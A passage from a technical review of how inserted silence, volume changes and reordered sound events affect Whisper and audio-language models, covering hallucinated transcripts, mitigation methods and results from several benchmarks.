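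None of these tests put silence inside the speech, where people naturally pause. In a 2024 study summarised by Zolkepli, Koenecke and colleagues used Whisper to transcribe more than 13,000 clips from AphasiaBank, a collection of speech by people with and without the language disorder aphasia. About 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had said, and the rate was higher for speakers with longer pauses. Those speakers also differ from others in other ways, so this is weaker evidence than a comparison between edited and unedited versions of the same recording, but it suggests that the problem isn't limited to artificial silence.

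### Removing non-speech first

One remedy is to take out the silence before Whisper receives it. A voice activity detector is a program that marks which parts of a recording contain speech. Barański and colleagues used one called SileroVAD, joined the parts it marked as speech and gave the result to Whisper. They measured the word error rate,

$$\mathrm{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N},$$

where $S$, $D$ and $I$ are the numbers of substituted, deleted and inserted words in the transcript and $N$ is the number of words the speaker said. The rate can exceed 100%, because there is no limit to the number of inserted words.

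For recordings with sounds added before or after the speech, the word error rate was 104.8% without the detector and 8.0% with SileroVAD. SileroVAD also reduced the share of recordings with a detected hallucination from 21.3% to 0.2%. An older detector, WebRTC, reduced the word error rate only to 68.3%, so the quality of the detector matters. Plain silence should be easier for a detector to recognise than these added sounds.

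Barański and colleagues also tried deleting repetitions and phrases on a list of hallucinations from the finished transcript. This gave a word error rate of 17.1%, or 6.5% when combined with SileroVAD. Filtering by the list misses any hallucination that isn't on it and deletes listed phrases even when somebody really said them.

If a voice activity detector in front of the recogniser works well, it removes the inserted silence, and Whisper receives almost the same audio with or without the edit. The test then mostly measures the detector. Removing silence would also be the wrong fix for an audio-language model that has to answer questions about pauses.

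### Changing the recogniser itself

As a safeguard, Whisper estimates the probability that a segment contains no speech. Aparin and colleagues explain that, by default, it discards the segment's text if this probability is above 0.6 and the average log-probability of the tokens, a measure of the model's confidence in the text, is below -1. The safeguard often fails because Whisper can be confident in made-up text while giving a low probability of "no speech".

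Several groups have therefore altered the network. In *Calm-Whisper*, Wang, Alhmoud and colleagues (2025) looked for the parts of large-v3's decoder most responsible for hallucinations. Each decoder layer has 20 attention heads, components that combine information from different positions in the text. Switching off three of the 20 reduced the hallucination rate on recordings of city noise from 99.97% to 24.10%. Retraining only those three heads, on non-speech recordings paired with empty transcripts, reduced it to 15.51%. Retraining the whole decoder the same way eliminated almost all hallucinations, but the model also stopped transcribing almost all real speech, and its word error rate rose to 100%.

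Two methods from 2026 adjust the network's internal activity while it runs, without changing its weights. Aparin and colleagues worked on the encoder, the half that processes the sound. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses the encoder's activity as a large set of features with only a few active at a time. They found the features that best predicted a hallucination and shifted the top ten in the opposite direction. Across all their non-speech test recordings, large-v3's hallucination rate fell from 86.88% to 27.33%. English transcription got only slightly worse, but on one set of Chinese recordings the share of wrong characters rose from 9.29% to 59.92%. The researchers think this is partly because the autoencoder had probably not learned from Chinese speech.

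Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection*, worked on the decoder. They compared its activity on non-speech recordings that produced text with its activity on those that correctly produced none, and extracted the main directions in which the two differ. If $h$ is the decoder's activity at a chosen layer and the rows of $B$ are those directions, the method replaces $h$ with

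$$\tilde{h} = h - \alpha\,(hB^{\top})B.$$

With $\alpha = 1$, this removes everything in $h$ that lies along the chosen directions. In large-v3, four directions were enough. Applying the change to every input reduced the average hallucination rate across three sizes of Whisper and three sets of recordings from 31.31% to 2.44%. Applying it only where Whisper's own estimate suggested that speech might be absent reduced the average to 3.74%, but did much less damage to real speech.

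All three groups tested large-v3 on UrbanSound8K, a collection of city sounds, and on clearly read English speech. The table shows the rates before and after each change, using the best combination of layers for Aparin and colleagues and the selective version for Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala.

| Method | Hallucination rate, city sounds | Word error rate, clear speech |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain three heads (Wang and colleagues) | 99.97% → 15.51% | 2.12% → 2.19% |
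| Shift encoder features (Aparin and colleagues) | 95.98% → 19.88% | 2.11% → 3.70% |
| Remove decoder directions (Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala) | 76.08% → 2.74% | 4.06% → 6.17% |

The starting figures differ by more than 20 percentage points for the same model and recordings, mostly because the groups counted differently. Wang and colleagues counted any text at all, while Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala counted only text that remained after Whisper's no-speech filter, so the "after" figures can't be ranked against each other.

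Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala also compared their selective method with WhisperX, which removes non-speech first. With large-v3, the selective method had a slightly lower average hallucination rate than WhisperX (4.09% against 5.24%), but a higher word error rate on clear speech (6.17% against 2.67%). It also rejected 2.86% of the recordings of real speech, while WhisperX rejected none. A separate detector still looks like the better choice where running one is practical.

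The experiments above used city noise and similar sounds, but Zolkepli also tested near-silence, with 42 clips of room tone at six noise levels and seven lengths. Large-v3 wrote words for 26 of them (61.9%) and output at least a punctuation mark for all 42. The Malay version that did worse with room tone around its phrases wrote words for only 7. Its developers had trained it on plenty of non-speech audio, but it also recovered far fewer spoken phrases (41.1%, against 69.8% for large-v3). Zolkepli concludes that it had learned to write less in general rather than to recognise silence.

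To avoid this, Zolkepli retrained large-v3 on two kinds of example: non-speech audio with an empty transcript, and synthetic voices speaking the phrases that Whisper tends to hallucinate. A model trained on both must use the audio to determine whether "thank you for watching" belongs in the transcript. Zolkepli compared 33 pairs of training runs that differed only in whether they included the spoken phrases. Including them reduced false text on real recordings without speech in 31 pairs and improved the recovery of genuine phrases in 32. The best model wrote words for 1 of the 42 room-tone clips and recovered 82.7% of the phrases. However, it still wrote words for 47.8% of the real recordings without speech, and its average character error rate across 58 languages rose from 30.5% to 39.8%.

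Audio-language models can also report events during silence. *ATTEST* (2026) presents a method for training models to list the events in long recordings with their start and end times. Its silence test inserts silence equal to 20% to 30% of each test recording's length, then counts the recordings in which a model reports at least one event in the silent part. Any such report is wrong, so the test needs no labels for the rest of the recording. Models trained with six variants of the method had overall hallucination rates between 30.5% and 32.8% on the same test recordings, with somewhat higher rates on recordings longer than two minutes.

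### Silence added to a written question

Silence can change answers even when the question has nothing to do with sound. Li, Lin and Lee (2025), in *When Silence Matters*, gave audio-language models written questions that need no audio, first alone and then with five seconds of silence attached. The questions came from three standard tests: GSM8K (arithmetic word problems), ARC-Challenge (school science) and MMLU (many academic subjects). They measured accuracy and a second quantity, the influence rate:

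$$\text{influence rate} = \frac{n_{ic} + n_{ci}}{N}.$$

Here $N$ is the number of questions, $n_{ic}$ is the number of answers that changed from incorrect to correct when the researchers added the audio, and $n_{ci}$ is the number that changed from correct to incorrect. The change in accuracy is $(n_{ic} - n_{ci})/N$, so changes in opposite directions cancel out, but they add up in the influence rate.

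Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, a model with about 3 billion parameters, answered 79.15% of the GSM8K questions correctly both without audio and with five seconds of silence. Its influence rate was 10.16%. About 5% of the answers changed from right to wrong and another 5% from wrong to right, so accuracy alone didn't show that the silence had an effect.

Unlike the flip rate, the influence rate requires knowing the correct answers. It also ignores changes from one wrong answer to another, so it can't be higher than the flip rate on the same questions. The flip rate may be much higher on arithmetic problems, which have many possible wrong answers.

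Li and colleagues tested silences of 1, 5, 10 and 30 seconds on GSM8K and ARC-Challenge. Longer silences lowered accuracy and raised the influence rate. Larger models were less affected than smaller ones of the same design, but all six models were affected. Microsoft's Phi-4-Multimodal was less stable than Qwen2.5-Omni-3B. Its accuracy on ARC-Challenge fell from 78.84% to 76.28% with silence, and its influence rate was 15.70%. All six models date from 2025, and newer ones may be more stable.

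In this experiment, Li and colleagues added audio to questions that had none, whereas inserting a pause lengthens a recording that the model already receives. Replacing a whole recording with silence is a third kind of edit, because it removes the evidence. *A Closer Look at Failure Modes in Temporal Understanding* (2026) found that this lowered accuracy to about the level of guessing. One of Li and colleagues' comparisons suggests that the presence of any audio accounts for much of the effect they measured. When they replaced the silence with faint noise, 5.7% of Qwen2.5-Omni-3B's GSM8K answers changed between right and wrong, about half the 10.16% that changed when they added silence to questions without audio. The 10.16% is therefore a poor estimate of how often a pause would change an answer about a recording.

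They also tested two remedies. Telling the model to focus on the input that contains useful information made little difference, and the influence rate for Qwen2.5-Omni-3B on GSM8K with silence was 10.54%. Majority voting worked better but required the model to answer each question eight times, with some randomness in its choice of words. Using the most common answer reduced the influence rate to 4.32% and raised accuracy with silence to 85.29%.

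Some of these changes might have happened without any silence. Li and colleagues do not report how often a model's answers change when it gets the same written questions twice with no audio. For most models, they had the software choose the most probable token at every step, which in principle gives the same answer each time. But tiny rounding differences between runs can change the choice when two tokens are almost equally probable, and one different word early in a long calculation can lead to a different result. The concern is greater for majority voting, because the eight answers are deliberately randomized, so a second vote on the same question will sometimes come out differently. In one experiment, on how the amount of randomness affects the results, they averaged over three random starting points, but this shows how much the overall scores vary, not how many individual answers change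 between identical runs. Running the 3-billion-parameter model twice on GSM8K without audio would show how much of the 10.16% to attribute to the silence.

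## Changing the volume

Changing the volume leaves every sound at its original time. The editor multiplies each sample $x$ by a number $g$, called the gain:

$$y = gx, \qquad g = 10^{G/20}.$$

Here $G$ is the change in decibels. A change of +6 dB gives $g = 10^{0.3} \approx 1.995$, which roughly doubles each sample, and a change of -6 dB roughly halves it.

For TREA, Bhattacharya and colleagues made individual events louder or quieter, but they don't say by how many decibels. As with the silence edit, their pooled results don't show how often this edit alone changed an answer.

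### Clipping

Audio files usually store samples as numbers between -1 and 1. If the highest sample in a recording is 0.6, adding 6 dB raises it to about 1.2, which is out of range. Most software then clips the sample, which means replacing it with 1.

Clipping cuts the tops off the sound waves. If the limit is 1, a pure tone that should peak at 1.2 has about 37% of its samples held at the limit. The flattened wave contains frequencies the original tone didn't have, which listeners hear as harshness. The altered copy is then both louder and distorted, so if the model's answer changes, the tester can't tell whether the volume or the distortion caused it.

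The largest gain that avoids clipping in this recording is $20\log_{10}(1/0.6)$, or about 4.4 dB. To make one event stand out by 6 dB more than this limit allows, an editor can turn down the other events instead.

### The whole recording or one event

In the example of a can, a dog and a bell, suppose the dog peaks at -14 dBFS and the bell at -6 dBFS, so the bell is 8 dB louder. Adding 6 dB to the whole recording keeps that difference. Raising the dog by 6 dB and lowering the bell by 6 dB changes the difference by 12 dB, so the dog ends up 4 dB louder than the bell. Changed answers are in bold.

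| Question | Original | Whole recording +6 dB | Dog +6 dB, bell -6 dB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which sound came directly after the can? | Dog | Dog | Dog |
| How many kinds of sound are there? | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Which has the higher peak, the dog or the bell? | Bell | Bell | **Dog** |
| At what level does the dog peak? | -14 dBFS | **-8 dBFS** | **-8 dBFS** |

Questions about which sound is nearer, or in the foreground, are harder to label. A louder bark often seems closer, but listeners also judge distance by other cues, such as echo, so after a 12 dB shift some people might place the dog in front of the bell and others might not. A tester who wants clear labels should probably leave such questions out.

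Turning down an event that is already faint can also change a count, because a listener who no longer hears it will report, say, two kinds of sound instead of three. Turning an event up causes a milder problem. In a recording like TREA's, it also raises the hiss in that event's clip, which may make the join with the next clip easier to hear.

Changing the volume of the whole recording is safer for most questions, especially for transcription, since a speaker's words don't depend on the playback level. *Speech Robust Bench* (Shah, Solans and colleagues, 2024) includes amplitude gain among 114 ways of making speech harder to recognise, and scores each by how much it raises the word error rate above the rate for clean speech.

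### What reaches the model

A model may never receive the volume change that the editor made, because the software that prepares its input often adjusts the level first.

Apertus 1.5 rescales every recording to a target peak of -3 dBFS, so the dog and the bell reach the model at -11 and -3 dBFS whether or not the editor first adds 6 dB to everything. But if the editor raises only the bell, from -6 to 0 dBFS, the software turns the whole recording down by 3 dB to meet the target. The bell still reaches the model at -3 dBFS, but the dog drops from -11 to -17 dBFS, and the can is quieter too. Rescaling multiplies every sample by the same number, so it can't undo a gain applied to only one event.

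A logarithmic spectrogram treats gain differently. Multiplying the samples by $g$ multiplies the power $P$ in each cell of the spectrogram by $g^2$, and the logarithm turns this into an addition:

$$\log_{10}(g^2P) = \log_{10}P + 2\log_{10}g = \log_{10}P + \frac{G}{10}.$$

Whisper's input stage then applies a few more steps, which Ahadzi, Pandey and Kinnunen (2026) set out in *A Temporal-Envelope Frontend with Learnable Per-Channel Energy Normalization for Whisper-Based Children's ASR*. If $L$ is the logarithm of the power in a cell and $L_{\max}$ is the highest such value in the recording, the network receives

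$$\hat{L} = \frac{\max(L,\; L_{\max} - 8) + 4}{4}.$$

The subtraction of 8 sets a floor 80 dB below the loudest cell. Adding 6 dB to the whole recording raises both $L$ and $L_{\max}$ by 0.6, so $\hat{L}$ rises by $0.6/4 = 0.15$ in every cell. The values mostly run from about -1 to 1, so this is 7.5% of the range. In a recording of ordinary level, digital silence sits at the floor, which moves with the peak, so its value rises too. A uniform volume change therefore reaches Whisper as a constant added to the whole spectrogram. Models whose encoders started from Whisper's, such as Qwen2-Audio, probably inherit this scaling.

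Subtracting a recording's average from its log spectrogram would remove the constant that a volume change adds. *A Comparison of Audio Signal Preprocessing Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017), a study of music tagging, describes a fuller version, which standardises each excerpt by its own overall mean and standard deviation.

None of these steps cancels a change to one event. If the editor raises the dog by 6 dB and the bell remains the loudest sound, the dog's cells rise by up to 0.15 and the others don't change. If the editor raises the loudest event, the floor rises too, which can erase faint sounds elsewhere in the recording. For example, a clock that ticks 70 dB below the loudest cell is above Whisper's floor. If the editor raises the loudest event by 6 dB and lowers the clock by 6 dB, the ticking is 82 dB below the loudest cell, and the input stage replaces it with the floor value.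 A timeline would still include the clock, though few people would hear it in a noisy room.

Some input stages do adapt to individual events. Ahadzi and colleagues replaced Whisper's scaling with per-channel energy normalisation, which divides the energy $E$ in each frequency band by a running average $M$ of that band's recent energy. The central term is

$$\frac{E}{(\varepsilon + M)^{\alpha}},$$

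where $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Training adjusts $\alpha$, which starts at 0.98. If an event's energy doubles and stays doubled, $M$ eventually doubles as well, and the ratio rises by a factor of only $2^{0.02}$, or about 1.4%. At the starting settings, the running average covers about 63% of the distance to a new level in 0.4 seconds. A two-second bark would therefore lose most of its extra loudness after the first moments, while a single knock would keep nearly all of it.

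Ahadzi and colleagues tested a new input stage for children's speech, in which loudness can jump suddenly. They retrained a small version of Whisper on recordings of schoolchildren, and the new stage lowered the word error rate from 13.16% to 11.08%. Changing only how energy is measured lowered the rate to 11.99%, which is more than half of the improvement.

### Loudness and emotion

People tend to shout when angry and speak softly when sad, so changing a voice's volume could change the correct answer to a question about the speaker's emotion. *Implicit Design Choices and Their Impact on Emotion Recognition Model Development* (2023) distinguishes added noise that changes how a listener judges the emotion from noise that doesn't, and warns that the choice between them can change conclusions about a model's robustness. The same distinction applies to changes in volume.

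Peng and Nuchged (2026), in *Separating Decision-Rule Misalignment from Readout-Coverage Limitations in Speech Language Models*, measured how closely volume tracks emotion in two collections of acted speech. In CREMA-D, angry clips were on average 13.7 dB louder than sad ones, and a randomly chosen angry clip was louder than a randomly chosen sad one 98% of the time. In VESUS, the average gap was 5.5 dB, and the angry clip was louder 74% of the time. A model could therefore do well on CREMA-D just by measuring volume. Such a model would label an angry clip as sad if it were turned down by 14 dB, although most people would probably still hear anger in the pitch and quality of the voice.

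To test for this, Peng and Nuchged set all the clips to the same loudness. They measured loudness by the root mean square, or RMS, of the samples. The gain that brings a clip of $n$ samples to a target $r$ is

$$g = \frac{r}{\mathrm{RMS}}, \qquad \mathrm{RMS} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}x_i^2}.$$

They also limited the peaks to prevent clipping in quiet recordings with a few loud moments. They then ran the original and equalised recordings through five audio-language models and trained simple classifiers to identify which of four emotions was present from each model's internal activity. Equalising the loudness changed the classifiers' accuracy by at most 2.2 percentage points. For Qwen2-Audio on CREMA-D, accuracy was 94.9% both before and after.

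Absolute level therefore explains very little of what those classifiers found. However, this result concerns the models' internal activity, and their answers could behave differently. The classifiers used a part of that activity that doesn't directly set the scores of the answer options, and the answers rarely changed when the researchers replaced similar parts in a separate experiment. The researchers also tested the part that does align with those scores, and its accuracy on CREMA-D again changed by no more than 2.2 points. This is better evidence that the answers would be stable, but counting the changed answers directly would settle the question.

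Peng and Nuchged note that level adjustment in the models' input stages may have contributed to the small effect. Equalisation also preserves changes in volume within a clip, so a sudden shout still stands out from the words around it.

### Whether models can tell that the volume changed

If a model gives the same answer at every volume, it may have recognised the sounds correctly each time, or its answer may have little to do with the recording. Asking the model about the volume itself helps to tell these two cases apart.

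In *VocalGrad*, Ryu and Yanaka (2026) made the volume of each of 100 short speech recordings rise or fall. The gain went from -6 to +6 dB, -12 to +12 dB or -18 to +18 dB, or the reverse, along one of four paths, including a steady ramp and a sudden jump halfway through. This produced 24 versions of each recording, or 2,400 in all, with about 0.4% of the samples clipped. The question was whether the volume increased or decreased over time.

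People answered every question correctly on a sample of 50 clips, with at least three listeners for each. All five audio-language models, including Google's Gemini 3 Flash, which the researchers set to reason only briefly, scored close to 50%, the level expected from guessing. The volume changed by at least 12 dB from the start of each clip to the end, so the difference was large enough to hear. Because of a mistake in choosing the clips for the human test, the volume followed different paths in the rising and falling clips, but this is unlikely to explain a perfect score.

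Kimi-Audio, the best of the five models across all nine kinds of change in the benchmark, got 50.5% on volume. It answered "increase" for only 0.8% of the clips, and because half the clips get quieter, always answering "decrease" would score 50%. Rewording the question to ask whether the loudness "rises or falls" barely changed its accuracy (50.1%). Replacing the speech with plain tones raised its accuracy to 57.5%, so the words in the recordings account for little of the problem.

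This habit would make Kimi-Audio look very stable in a test that counts changed answers. If a tester turned the whole recording up or down, the model would almost always keep its answer of "decrease", as it should after a label-preserving edit. But it would also keep that answer if the tester reversed the direction of the change within the recording, when it should switch.

The later stages of these models do receive information about the volume, though. Ryu and Yanaka trained a linear classifier on the activity in the final layer of the language model, and it identified the direction of the volume change almost perfectly. They then retrained only Kimi-Audio's output head, the last component, which turns internal activity into scores for possible words. This raised accuracy on volume to 88.2%, but accuracy on changes in the pitch of a voice reached only 57.0%. Retraining layers throughout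 the model brought volume to 100% and pitch to 98.7%. Much of the failure on volume therefore occurs when the model turns available information into a word. A volume edit could still affect Kimi-Audio's other answers, even though the model can't report the change.

In *SonicBench*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) found a wider range of ability. Their benchmark covers 12 physical properties of sound, with 200 questions on each. Half the loudness questions present two four-second clips, with half a second of silence between them, and ask which is louder. The other half ask the model to judge a single clip. The differences are well above the smallest that people can notice.

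| | Compare two clips | Judge one clip |
|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 77% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 80% | 70% |
| Kimi-Audio | 66% | 70% |
| GPT-4o-Audio | 55% | 49% |

Random guessing would score 50%. The human figures are approximate because they come from three people who each answered ten questions of each type. Qwen3-Omni and the older Qwen2.5-Omni shared the best combined score, 75%, and many other models scored near 50%.

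People probably found single clips harder because a sound has no fixed loudness until someone sets the playback volume. The two types of question also need different edits. Turning everything up can change the correct answer about a single clip, but not about which of two clips is louder. Turning up only one of the two can reverse that comparison. A model that rescales every waveform to the same peak loses most of the evidence for judging a single clip but keeps what it needs to compare two.

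Several differences between the tasks may explain why Kimi-Audio's 66% on comparisons seems at odds with its result on VocalGrad. Sun and colleagues put a pause between the clips and had the model choose A or B, while Ryu and Yanaka changed the volume within one stretch of speech and required the word "increase" or "decrease". Kimi-Audio's strong tendency to answer "decrease" probably accounts for much of the gap. Testers should therefore use more than one form of question to find out whether a model can detect a volume change.

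Questions about distance were much harder. No model scored above 55% on them overall, compared with 80% for people. A tester could therefore learn little about a volume edit from these models' answers, even if it were clear which sound should seem nearer after the edit.

Sun and colleagues also trained small classifiers on the output of eight models' audio encoders. The classifiers typically answered more than 60% of loudness questions correctly, even where the complete model was close to guessing. They had only 50 training examples per question type, so the encoders may well preserve more information about loudness than these scores show. Like VocalGrad's result, this one places much of the failure after the encoder.

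These scores affect how to read a low flip rate on TREA's volume edits. Qwen3-Omni can usually tell which of two clips is louder, so if it kept its answers about the order of events, it would probably be ignoring a difference it can detect. Audio Flamingo 3 scored 50% on loudness in both benchmarks, so if it kept its answers, the tester would also need to check that they were correct and that they changed when the order of events changed.

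## Reordering sound events

Reordering changes when each sound happens but not the sounds themselves. For TREA, Bhattacharya and colleagues shuffle events only in duration questions, where the correct answer should stay the same. *FESTA*, also by Bhattacharya and colleagues, swaps events in order questions, where the correct answer should change.

### Cutting and rejoining

In the seven-second example of a can (1 second), a dog (2 seconds) and a bell (4 seconds), moving the bell ahead of the dog takes four steps:

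1. Find the boundaries. At 16,000 samples a second, they come after samples 16,000 and 48,000.
2. Cut the recording there, which gives pieces of 16,000, 32,000 and 64,000 samples.
3. Choose a new order, in this case can, bell, dog.
4. Join the pieces.

If the pieces are $s_1, \ldots, s_n$ and $\pi$ is a permutation (a rearrangement of the numbers 1 to $n$), the altered copy is

$$(s_{\pi(1)}, s_{\pi(2)}, \ldots, s_{\pi(n)}).$$

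Three events have 6 possible orders and four have 24, so one recording can supply many altered copies.

The reordered copy has the same samples, total length, highest peak and event lengths as the original. Software that rescales every recording to a fixed peak therefore scales both versions by the same amount. However, swapping two events of different lengths also moves anything between them. If the can and the bell change places, the dog is still the second sound but starts at second 4 instead of second 1.

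TREA's joined recordings suit this edit because the original already has seams between its sounds, and the altered copy has the same number.

### Overlap, background and cause

Sounds in everyday recordings often overlap, as *Multi-Domain Audio Question Answering Benchmark Toward Acoustic Content Reasoning* (2025) points out. If the bell starts while the dog is still barking, no single cut separates them, and moving the bell also moves the end of the bark. A shared background can cause problems too. If a car approaches throughout the recording, reordering makes the engine noise jump up or down in volume at each join, and a model could react to the jumps instead of the new order.

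One way to reorder sound events is to add them to an unbroken background. In *On Temporal Binding in Large Audio Language Models*, Primus and Widmer (2026) mixed two ESC-50 sounds into a background recording, then mixed them into the same background in the opposite order. They didn't insert any kind of sound that an automatic tagger had already detected in the background.

Another way to get a reordered pair is to find real recordings in which the same two kinds of event happen in opposite orders. *CompA* (Ghosh, Seth and colleagues, 2023) uses such recordings for most of its test. This keeps the natural background, but the two recordings may also have different sound sources, rooms and microphones. If the model's answer changes between them, that is therefore weaker evidence that it responded to the order.

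In *STAR-Bench*, Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025) cut recordings into three segments, shuffled them and asked models to restore the original order. Each recording had a natural order because it captured either a continuous process, such as pouring water or a passing car, or events with a usual sequence, such as a firework followed by a cheering crowd. People restored the order in 88.0% of cases and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 58.5%, compared with 14.3% for guessing. The human score may be somewhat inflated, because the researchers kept only questions that at least two-thirds of their experts had solved. Gemini's score rose to 99% when it also received the uncut recording, so it could match segments to a reference but often failed to work out the order from the segments alone.

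Such expectations complicate an order test. If an editor puts the cheering before the firework and a model still answers that the firework came first, the model may have relied on what usually happens. This problem is less likely with TREA's unrelated sounds, since few people would expect to hear a rooster and a washing machine in a particular order.

### Reordering speech

Reordering the words in a recording changes the correct transcript. If an editor swaps "dog" and "cat" in a recording of "the dog chased the cat", a recogniser that still outputs the original sentence makes two substitutions in five words, a word error rate of 40%. The same edit wouldn't change the answer to "how many people are speaking?" Speakers run words together, so cutting between words tends to leave unnatural transitions.

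When a tester shuffles longer pieces of speech, the words still carry clues to the original order. *Audio-R1* (2026) describes a task in which a model must restore the order of three shuffled segments of a conversation. It lists pronouns and links between questions and their answers among the useful clues.

Audio-language models can get word order wrong even in unedited recordings. In an example from *HalluAudio* (2026), Qwen2-Audio wrongly answered that "and" came before "used" in a recording.

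### Which swaps change the answer

The table shows the correct answers for the can, dog and bell after each possible swap of two events. Changed answers are in bold.

| Question | Original | Swap can and dog | Swap can and bell | Swap dog and bell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the dog come before the bell? | Yes | Yes | **No** | **No** |
| Which sound came first? | Can | **Dog** | **Bell** | Can |
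| Which sound lasted longest? | Bell | Bell | Bell | Bell |

All three swaps preserve the correct answer to the duration question. If a model tends to name the last sound as the longest, shuffling will reveal this because the model's answer will change.

If the can comes first, swapping the dog and the bell preserves the answer to "which sound came first?", but swapping the can with either of them changes it. A tester could use both kinds of swap to check that a model changes its answer only when the relevant event moves. FESTA uses only swaps that change the answer, as input to its confidence score.

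The simplest question for a reordering test is whether one named event came before another. Swapping the two events reverses the correct answer, whatever else is in the recording. Most of the tests below use questions of this form.

### Early tests with captions

Some of the first tests were on audio-text models, which match recordings with written captions. One encoder turns the recording into a vector, another does the same for the caption, and the similarity of the two vectors measures how well the recording and caption match. The best-known models of this type are called CLAP, for contrastive language-audio pretraining.

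*Audio-Text Models Do Not Yet Leverage Natural Language* (Wu, Nieto and colleagues, 2023) edited the captions rather than the recordings. It swapped the two events in captions such as "two cars drive past before a distant semi truck honks", then searched for the original recording with each version. A model that represents order should do worse with the swapped caption. The paper's baseline, similar to the leading systems in a 2022 competition, did equally well or marginally better with the swapped captions.

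The baseline pools its audio information over time, for example by averaging. If $v_t$ is the vector for moment $t$ of a recording with $T$ moments, the average is

$$\bar{v} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} v_t.$$

Averaging vectors gives the same result in any order, so it loses the order of events, except for any information each moment's vector contains about neighbouring moments. Wu and colleagues replaced the pooling with a small Transformer, a type of network that can use position. When they swapped the events, the new model's success rate fell by 27 percentage points, as it should for a model that represents order.

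They then replaced "before" with "after", or the reverse, and checked whether the original caption matched the recording better than the altered one. The Transformer model was correct 55% of the time. Training on 50,000 additional joined recordings, with captions that stated the order, raised this by 13 points. The baseline stayed at 51% with the same extra training, which suggests that its design was the obstacle. Yet the baseline remained better at ordinary searches, so a developer comparing only search scores would have chosen the model that ignored order. On one standard test, the right recording was among the baseline's top ten results 79.0% of the time, against 73.0% for the Transformer.

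CompA made the test more demanding by pairing recordings as well as captions. It has 400 sets on the order of events, each with the same two kinds of event in opposite orders. A quarter of the sets also include a recording in which the events happen at the same time. If $s(C, A)$ is the similarity between caption $C$ and recording $A$, a model passes the text test on a pair only if

$$s(C_0, A_0) > s(C_1, A_0) \quad\text{and}\quad s(C_1, A_1) > s(C_0, A_1).$$

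The model must choose the right caption for both recordings. The audio test requires it to choose the right recording for both captions, and the group score requires it to pass both tests.

| | Text | Audio | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 90.6% | 91.2% | 87.4% |
| Best existing model | 24.0% | 9.3% | 5.5% |
| CompA-CLAP | 40.7% | 35.6% | 33.9% |
| Random choice | 19.7% | 19.7% | 16.7% |

Ghosh and colleagues trained a model called CompA-CLAP on captions with altered event order. The best existing model scored well below random choice on the audio test, probably because it gave the two captions nearly identical vectors. It would then match both captions to the same recording, which always fails the test.

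Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *T-CLAP*, also trained a model on order contrasts. They joined ESC-50 clips and wrote a correct and a reversed caption for each result, and had language models write reversed captions for existing recordings. During training, they added a penalty that falls as the recording's vector $E^a$ becomes more similar to the correct caption $E^t$ than to the reversed one $E^{\hat{t}}$:

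$$L_t = \sum_{i}\log\left(1 + e^{\,E_i^a \cdot E_i^{\hat{t}} \;-\; E_i^a \cdot E_i^t}\right),$$

where the sum runs over the recordings, numbered $i$.

T-CLAP chose the correct caption over the reversed one 87.2% of the time, while earlier models scored between 45.7% and 56.2%. Some of this advantage may come from the style of the captions. Yuan and colleagues noticed that the language models overused certain wording, such as "first", in reversed captions, so they mixed in template captions to limit the problem. Caption style can't help in their other test, which gives the model one caption and two recordings with opposite orders. T-CLAP still scored 72.0% there, compared with 44.1% to 55.6% for the earlier models.

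### Mirrored pairs

An audio-language model may score well on plain questions only because it has a habit that happens to suit them. Kuan and Lee (2024) checked for this in *Can Large Audio-Language Models Truly Hear?* by asking the same question about both recordings in each CompA pair, such as whether the dog barked before the car horn sounded. The correct answer was "yes" for one recording and "no" for the other.

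Qwen2-Audio answered "yes" 99.4% of the time. Its accuracy was 50.0%, but it got both recordings right in only 0.4% of pairs. Random guessing would get both right in 25% of pairs. The best model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, got both right in 19.9%, though about a third of its replies contained no usable "yes" or "no". Asking SALMONN-13B to describe the sequence of sounds before answering raised the share of pairs it got fully right from 12.6% to 23.9%.

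In *Don't CLAP*, Cheng and Lerch (2026) applied the idea to music, where separate tracks for each instrument let researchers match paired clips much more closely. They made 300 pairs of mixes that differed only in which of two instruments entered first. The later instrument was silent for the first five seconds. Each pair had two captions, "A enters before B" and "B enters before A", each correct for one mix.

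A model that always prefers "the guitar enters before the piano" is right about one mix and wrong about the other, so a preference for certain wording results in a score of exactly 50%. Four audio-text models and Qwen2-Audio scored between 49.7% and 53.8%, and none was clearly better than chance.

Qwen2-Audio answered 69.0% of order questions correctly on another set of recordings that didn't come in mirrored pairs, compared with 57.3% when it received only the captions. But its accuracy with audio was 92% where its caption-only choice was right and 38% where that choice was wrong, so the sound evidently did little to correct the preference it had from the captions alone. Its accuracy fell to 53.7% on the mirrored pairs, though Cheng and Lerch caution that the two sets contain different kinds of recording, so the fall may have other causes too.

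For the audio-text models, much of the problem comes from how they encode captions. Exchanging two instruments' roles, timbres or order in a caption moved its vector by a median distance of 0.007 to 0.030, depending on the model, while paraphrasing the caption without changing its meaning moved it by 0.062 to 0.122. When the original and exchanged captions have almost the same vector, a model can't reliably match a recording to the right one, even with a perfect audio encoder.

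### Recent audio-language models

Newer audio-language models do considerably better than chance on questions about the order of sounds. In *Augmenting Large Audio-Language Models with Frame-Level Grounding for Fine-Grained Temporal Perception*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-Omni on questions about ten-second recordings. The model got 71.5% right on order, 50.9% on duration and 43.9% on counting.

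They then let the model consult a separate network that marks when a named sound starts and stops. Accuracy on duration rose to 83.0%, but accuracy on order rose only to 74.2%, a gain of four correct answers out of 151. Most of the errors on order evidently had some cause other than a lack of exact boundaries. The model may have misidentified sounds or compared their positions incorrectly.

*A Closer Look at Failure Modes in Temporal Understanding* uses longer lists of options and real recordings in which sounds may overlap. Its 1,657 questions ask which of four sounds started first (528 questions), ended last (499) or lasted longest (630). To keep the answers clear, it includes only questions where the correct sound's start, end or duration differs from each of the others by at least one second. The table shows accuracy with audio and no caption, where guessing gives 25%.

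| | Started first | Ended last | Lasted longest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 60.4% | 56.7% | 58.1% |
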